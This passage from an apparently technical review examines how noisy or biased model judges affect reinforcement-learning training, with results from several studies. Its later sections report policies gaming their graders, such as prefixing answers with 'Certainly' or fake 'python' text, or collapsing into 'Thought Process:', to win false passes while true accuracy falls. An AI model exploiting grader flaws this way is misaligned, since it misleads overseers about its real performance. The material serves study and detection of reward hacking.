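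Removing criteria does not help in itself. When Yin and colleagues removed random criteria at the same rate as RAR², the policy did worse than with the full rubric on all five test sets. On HealthBench, it scored 43.1%, compared with 46.2% for the full rubric and 49.7% for RAR². However, the random choice stayed the same throughout training, so some criteria never counted towards the reward, whereas RAR² can drop a criterion in one step and use it in the next. A new random choice at every step would have been a fairer test.

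A simpler gate that uses the point estimate of reliability, as in the table of three criteria, scored 48.7% on HealthBench. It achieved most of the gain there and on the other test sets, so a trainer could start with this version, which needs only a few lines of arithmetic.

The threshold needs more care:

| Required probability | Criteria dropped on HealthBench | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
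| No gate | 0% | 46.2% |
| 0.40 | 1.6% | 46.7% |
| 0.55 | between 1.6% and 25.8% | 49.7% |
| 0.70 | 25.8% | 44.6% |

With a threshold of 0.70, the policy did worse on every test set than it did without a gate. The useful range of thresholds is narrow. Since the prior probability is 0.48, the best threshold probably depends on the prior as well as the judge.

### Steadier verdicts can be less accurate

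Yin and colleagues also tried greedy decoding (temperature 0) for the judge. This made the judge more consistent, but choosing a judge by consistency alone would have been a mistake, because its agreement with experts was more than 15% lower than with random sampling and high reasoning effort on both HealthBench and PRBench.

RAR²'s reliability formula also measures only consistency, so the gate removes random errors and keeps systematic ones. Yin and colleagues therefore compared the decisions with expert labels. On PRBench, agreement rose from 72.2% with the plain reward to 95.9% with RAR², where experts could also label an item "drop". The gate can hardly explain so large a rise, because it dropped only 15.1% of the items and does not change the verdicts on the rest. The plain reward disagreed with the experts on 27.8% of the items, so even if every dropped item had been a disagreement,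 12.7% would have remained. However, the reported share of passes and fails that the experts reversed is only 1.8%. Some of the verdicts or expert labels must have differed between the two comparisons, so the figures are weak evidence that the gate itself selects accurate verdicts.

RAR² helped most when the judge was weakest. With the judge's reasoning effort set to low, RAR² scored 6.7% higher than POW3R on HealthBench and 12.2% higher on PRBench, in relative terms. Using seven verdicts instead of five took 40% more judge calls and changed the scores by at most about half a point. Because the calls run in parallel, training took less than 3% longer than with the plain reward, but the calls still cost money.

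### From criteria to whole prompts

*Rubrics as Rewards* points out that a single correct-or-incorrect verdict is a rubric with one criterion. None of the four methods changes the advantages in that case. RRT gives every passing answer one quality and every failing answer another, and SD normalization turns any two such values into the same advantages as 1 and 0. SD normalization also cancels any POW3R or DIVA weight on a lone criterion. If RAR² drops the criterion as unreliable, no weight remains, so the safeguard restores it.

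These methods are used to choose between sources of evidence about the same answers. A weight on a whole prompt instead sets how much that prompt counts relative to others, so it must multiply the advantages after normalization, which would otherwise cancel it. RRT can't supply this weight, because normalization also removes the overall scale of its qualities. RRT's check on bad criteria compares them with other criteria, so it can't be used on a prompt with only one verdict per answer, though a second judge's verdicts could provide the comparison.

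The reliability calculation carries over more easily. If the three criteria in the RAR² example form one rubric with equal weights, and the same four answers appear in the same order in each row, the answers' total scores are 0.80, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.20, with a variance of 0.096. The noise variances of the three averages are 0, 0.04 and 0.06. If the errors on different criteria are independent, the noise variance of the total is 0.10 / 9 = 0.011. The reliability of the prompt's reward is then (0.096 − 0.011) / 0.096 = 0.88. Dropping the random criterion raises the reliability to 0.95.

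A trainer could use that figure as the prompt's weight, since the least-squares weight for numerical scores is the signal share, and reliability is an upper limit on that share. The gate improves the ranking within a group, and the weight then reduces the influence of prompts whose rewards remain noisy.

Dropping a prompt is riskier than dropping a criterion, because the policy then learns nothing from that prompt. When RAR² removes a criterion, the policy still learns from the rest of the rubric, yet a threshold of 0.70 erased the benefit. Low reliability may also mean only that the current answers are similar, which can change as the policy improves. For whole prompts, a gradual weight with a minimum above zero is therefore safer than a gate.

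## Which judge errors harm training, and how to check that reweighting helps

Giving less weight to prompts that the judge scores inaccurately also reduces what the policy can learn from hard prompts. Reweighting therefore helps only if the judge's errors would have done more harm than this loss, which depends on the kind of error. Random errors mostly slow training, while errors that the policy can learn to trigger may halt or ruin it. The weights described so far are based on the assumption that errors are random.

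### Does random noise lower the end point?

Rad and colleagues argue that random errors change how fast a policy learns but not where it ends up, as long as J is positive. In their simplest model, the policy gives either a correct or an incorrect answer to a prompt. In large groups, SD normalization puts a gap of J / √(m(1 − m)) between the average advantages of correct and incorrect answers. The average update moves the log-odds of a correct answer by this gap times p(1 − p), and converting log-odds back into a probability brings in p(1 − p) again:

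dp/dt = η · J / √(m(1 − m)) · p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive when p is between 0 and 1, so with a positive J the success rate keeps rising towards 1, however noisy the judge is. (A prompt with p = 0 stays there, because the policy never produces a correct answer to reinforce.)

The paper estimates that a judge with J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps. On hard prompts, the equation implies a slowdown larger than 1/J, because training speed relative to a perfect judge is the attenuation factor α, not J. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, raising p from 0.01 to 0.5 takes 2.3 times as many steps as with a perfect judge, compared with the 1.25 times that 1/J would give.

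In the experiment with corrupted test results mentioned earlier, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with groups of eight responses and no penalty for diverging from the reference model. They ran each setting five times. The table gives accuracy on 594 other problems after 1,410 steps.

| J | False-pass rate f | False-fail rate 1 − t | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
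| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |

These results support the prediction about direction, but they provide little evidence about the end point because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped. The researchers take no position on the end point.

The two rows with J = 0.3 suggest that false passes harm training more than false fails. The equation above explains this difference better than Rad and colleagues do. At p = 0.13, the false passes inflate the SD so much that the gap between correct and incorrect answers is 0.68, compared with 1.55 for the judge that makes only false fails. Rad and colleagues connect the difference to their result that the policy's remaining error shrinks like 1/t² over training time when the judge makes no false fails, and like 1/t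 when it does. That result applies only to a nearly perfect policy, and it implies that the judge with no false fails should do better, but that judge did worse.

The proof by El Mansouri and colleagues that noise lowers the end point includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which Rad and colleagues leave out of their main result. When Rad and colleagues add such a penalty, the success rate stops rising where the penalty balances the reward:

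β · (logit p − logit p_ref) = R · J · p(1 − p) / √(m(1 − m))

Here β is the weight of the penalty, R is the strength of the reward term and p_ref is the reference model's success rate. The reward side now depends on the judge's noise, so training with a noisier judge settles at a lower success rate. With p_ref = 0.1 and R = 20β, training settles at p = 0.94 with a perfect judge and at p = 0.88 with a judge that has t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. With R = 2,000β, both values exceed 0.99. The two theories therefore agree when they make the same assumption about the penalty.

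The penalty in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments was probably too weak, though, to explain most of the losses they measured, and Rad and colleagues' noisy runs fell behind with no penalty. The penalty may still have contributed, because in Rad and colleagues' model R shrinks when the policy spreads its answers over many solutions, and even a weak penalty could matter when R is small.

Gupta and Joshi also attribute the disagreement to the penalty, the fixed budget and the missing clipping, and warn that longer training alone may not close the gap. Training with and without the penalty until the curves flatten would settle the question, but neither study did this.

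### Noise in single answers and in whole groups

Random errors can also follow different patterns within a group. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, using the share of tests passed as the reward. They flipped 10% of the test results in four patterns. The table gives the final score on 90 other problems, graded without noise, with the number of runs in brackets.

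| What each flip affects | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.884 (4) | 0.884 (3) |
| All results for the whole group | 0.883 (6) | 0.895 (3) |
| One test, for the whole group | 0.881 (2) | 0.869 (1) |
| All results for one answer | 0.863 (2) | 0.835 (1) |
| One test result for one answer | 0.852 (2) | 0.864 (1) |

Judge errors that flipped every reward in a group did the least damage. Such a flip reverses the sign of every advantage, so with a 10% chance of a flip, the average advantage is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the correct one. A whole-group flip also keeps equal rewards equal, whereas flips of individual rewards can create a false difference between equally wrong answers, which SD normalization then enlarges.

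The most thorough tests used whole-group flips on Qwen3-8B. Scores late in training stayed within one point of the noise-free average at flip rates up to 20%, were two points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. However, the 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Tolerance also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

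Plesner and colleagues drew new reward flips each time a prompt came up, so a prompt with reversed rewards in one epoch usually had correct ones in the next. A judge with a wrong reference answer would reverse the rewards on that prompt every time. Suppose a judge has t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 on 90% of prompts, and t = 0.1 and f = 0.9 on the rest. Its overall J is high, at 0.64, but J is −0.8 on the reversed prompts, and training makes the policy worse on them.

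### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

A systematic error depends on some feature of the answer besides its correctness, such as a phrase it contains or the language it is written in. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added such errors to a perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers. They trained two models for 500 steps, with 64 questions per step and four answers per question. The table shows the share of new questions that the trained models answered correctly on one attempt.

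| Added error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random false passes, 50% | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random false fails, 50% | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

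Before training, the models answered 20.6% and 16.2% correctly. Systematic false fails did little lasting harm, because the policy could learn to avoid them. Even a checker that failed every correct answer in English only delayed learning, because Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo inserted repetitive words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

Systematic false passes were much worse. With the checker that accepted near misses, f rose to almost 1 by about step 50. Nearly every answer then passed, so the groups became unanimous and learning stalled. With "Certainly", the policy put the word in front of mostly sound arithmetic. With "python", it wrote code-like text followed by an invented result, and its accuracy collapsed. The pattern also appeared in repeats with three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model.

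The collapse shows that a policy can get worse even when J is not negative. This checker passes every correct answer, so t = 1 and J = 1 − f, which can never be negative. Rad and colleagues' model assumes that all incorrect answers have the same chance of passing. Suppose instead that 20% of answers are correct, 10% are wrong but contain the trigger, and 70% are wrong without it. Then f = 0.125 and J = 0.875, close to its maximum of 1. In a large group, however, correct answers and wrong answers with the trigger both get an advantage of +1.53. The trigger is probably also easier to learn, because it works on every prompt, whereas a correct sum works on only one.

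Egashira and colleagues then used three-word phrases as triggers, with one training run for each of 51 phrases. They measured each phrase's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to answers containing the phrase. Four of the phrases show how weakly the initial error rate predicts the outcome:

| Phrase | Share of answers with it before training | Conditional advantage | Final true accuracy |
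|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

A phrase that usually accompanied wrong answers led to collapse if it was common. If it was rare, it faded as the policy learned to answer correctly without it. A phrase that accompanied correct answers spread with them, and learning stalled once the phrase alone was enough to pass the judge.

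In another test, the researchers had the checker accept near misses on only one side of the right number instead of both. This lowered the initial false-pass rate but made the final policy worse, possibly because the policy learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

With a perfect checker at every tenth step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse required a perfect checker at every second step. The triggers usually remained in the answers, but once the faulty checker passed every answer, its steps produced no updates, so the policy learned only from the perfect checker.

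### Leaky test suites and model judges

Researchers planted those errors deliberately, whereas *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied errors already present in a widely used set of Python tests. The original tests, about three per problem, always accept certain wrong programs. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems, using either these tests or a stricter set of about 105 per problem, and fixed the main analyses before collecting the data.

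After 400 steps, models trained with the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher on held-out problems than models trained with the original tests, across five seeds (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the share of false passes didn't grow during training. The held-out gap was similar in two other model families.

Policies therefore do not always exploit persistent errors. In the largest category of false passes, all 55 wrong programs were different, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes. Apparently no single trick worked across problems. This result comes from small models and short training, so a stronger policy might still find one.

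Zhang could also predict where the false passes would occur. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs per problem, and Zhang counted those that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false passes rewarded during training. About half of those false passes were wrong programs, and the rest were unclear cases or came from flaws in the stricter tests.

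Model judges are easier to exploit because one phrase may work on many prompts. Gupta and Joshi describe a run where 94% of the policy's answers became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. In another study, five of ten runs collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty answers. When a weak judge graded answers against medical rubrics, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

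Plesner and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they replaced the tests with a language model that predicted the test results. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, the policy's final score was 0.869, close to the 0.884 it reached with real tests. With Qwen3-4B, the policy's score peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Each result comes from one run, and the two judges graded different answers, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the judges' weaknesses mattered.

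### Why consistency checks and old error rates miss these errors

Consistency checks can't detect an error that the judge always repeats. For example, if a judge passes every answer beginning with "Certainly", a gate based on repeated verdicts keeps this error, and a weight based on contrast gives it more influence when only some of the answers begin that way.

Making a judge more consistent can make its errors easier to exploit. When the "python" trigger worked 80% of the time instead of always, training was slow but did not fully collapse. When it worked half the time, the policy did not exploit it. This is another reason to be cautious about setting a judge's temperature to 0.

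Outdated error rates can also lead the trainer to raise the weights on exploited prompts. Suppose a trainer measures t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, and the policy solves a prompt 10% of the time. The pass rate is 0.18 and the least-squares weight is 0.49. The policy then learns a trigger, and f rises to 0.6 while t and the true success rate stay the same. The pass rate is now 0.63. With the old error rates, the trainer estimates a success rate of 0.66 and raises the weight to 0.77. With the current rates, the weight would fall to 0.12.

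### A procedure for checking the weights

Checking whether reweighting helps requires at least a held-out set of prompts with trusted labels, which can come from experts, an answer key or thorough tests. The training judge must not grade the answers to these prompts. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, an early version of the evaluation reused the training reward, and the policy rewarded only for format appeared to have an accuracy near 100% when its true accuracy was at most 26%.

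The held-out set should be large, and every policy should answer the same prompts. If two policies differ in correctness on 20% of the prompts, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points with 500 prompts and one with 2,000.

The trainer should split results by difficulty, measured by the starting policy's success rate under the trusted grader. A weight that suppresses rare successes could raise accuracy by four points on easy prompts and three on medium ones while lowering it by four on hard ones. With equal numbers of each, average accuracy would still rise by one point. The trainer should also check how many prompts the policy solves at least once in, say, 16 attempts, because a policy can become more reliable on familiar prompts while losing its rare successes on others.

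Reweighting prompts changes the overall size of the updates as well as their distribution between prompts, so the control run should give every prompt the same weight, scaled to make the average update as large as in the weighted run. Step size can matter more than the weights. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, accuracy after 80 steps was 45.4% at a learning rate of 0.000003, 52.6% at 0.00001 and 37.2% at 0.00003, while the averages of four weighting and normalization variants differed by only four points.

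**Shuffled weights.** Another control is to compute the weights as usual, then shuffle them among the prompts in each batch. This keeps the same weights but removes their connection to the judge's reliability. Shuffling only among prompts of similar difficulty is a stricter test, because it preserves any extra emphasis on easy or hard prompts. If the original weights do no better than the shuffled ones, the estimates of judge error don't explain any improvement from reweighting.

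A training run with random rewards checks whether the benchmark can detect useful training at all. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gain was largely absent in other model families, so a test of reweighting should include more than one family and a benchmark newer than the models.

Each method should be run with several seeds. In Plesner and colleagues' main runs, final scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.3 to 1.9 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points and five seeds per method, the difference between two methods' mean scores has a standard error of about 0.95 points, so a two-point gain is barely distinguishable from chance. The trainer should report every seed at the same step, since averaging can hide a collapse and choosing the best checkpoint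 can hide a late decline. If half of all runs collapse, there is a one-in-eight chance that a set of three runs will include no collapse.

**Current error rates.** The trainer should measure t and f again on answers from the current policy, starting within the first 50 steps, because f can approach 1 that early. With 100 labelled incorrect answers at each check, a rise in f from 0.1 to 0.2 is about two standard errors. Having the judge regrade a stored set of early answers also helps explain a change. If the judge's error rates are stable on the stored answers but worse on the current ones, the policy has moved towards answers that the judge grades badly. If both have changed, the judge or its settings may have changed.

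Each failure has a different sign:

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| Random noise slows learning | True accuracy rises slowly, while t and f stay about the same |
| The policy exploits false passes | The judge's pass rate rises, true accuracy stalls or falls, and f rises on current answers |
| The judge passes everything | Almost every group is a unanimous pass, and updates nearly stop |
| The judge is reversed on some prompts | True accuracy falls on those prompts from early in training, although the overall J is positive |
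| The error rates are out of date | Weights rise on prompts where newly measured J has fallen |
| The weights suppress hard prompts | Accuracy improves on easy prompts but falls behind the control on hard ones |
| Step size explains the gain | The control with equal weights and matched updates does as well |
| Difficulty explains the gain | Weights shuffled among prompts of similar difficulty do as well |
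| Chance explains the gain | The lead changes sign between seeds |

The full comparison includes the weighted method, the matched control, both kinds of shuffled weights and a reference run with trusted rewards. With five seeds each, that is 25 runs, or 1,600 GPU-hours at the 64 per run that Plesner and colleagues report. A trainer without that much compute should drop the shuffled controls before the trusted held-out set or the repeated measurements of t and f, because the trusted labels can show whether there is any gain for the shuffled controls to explain.
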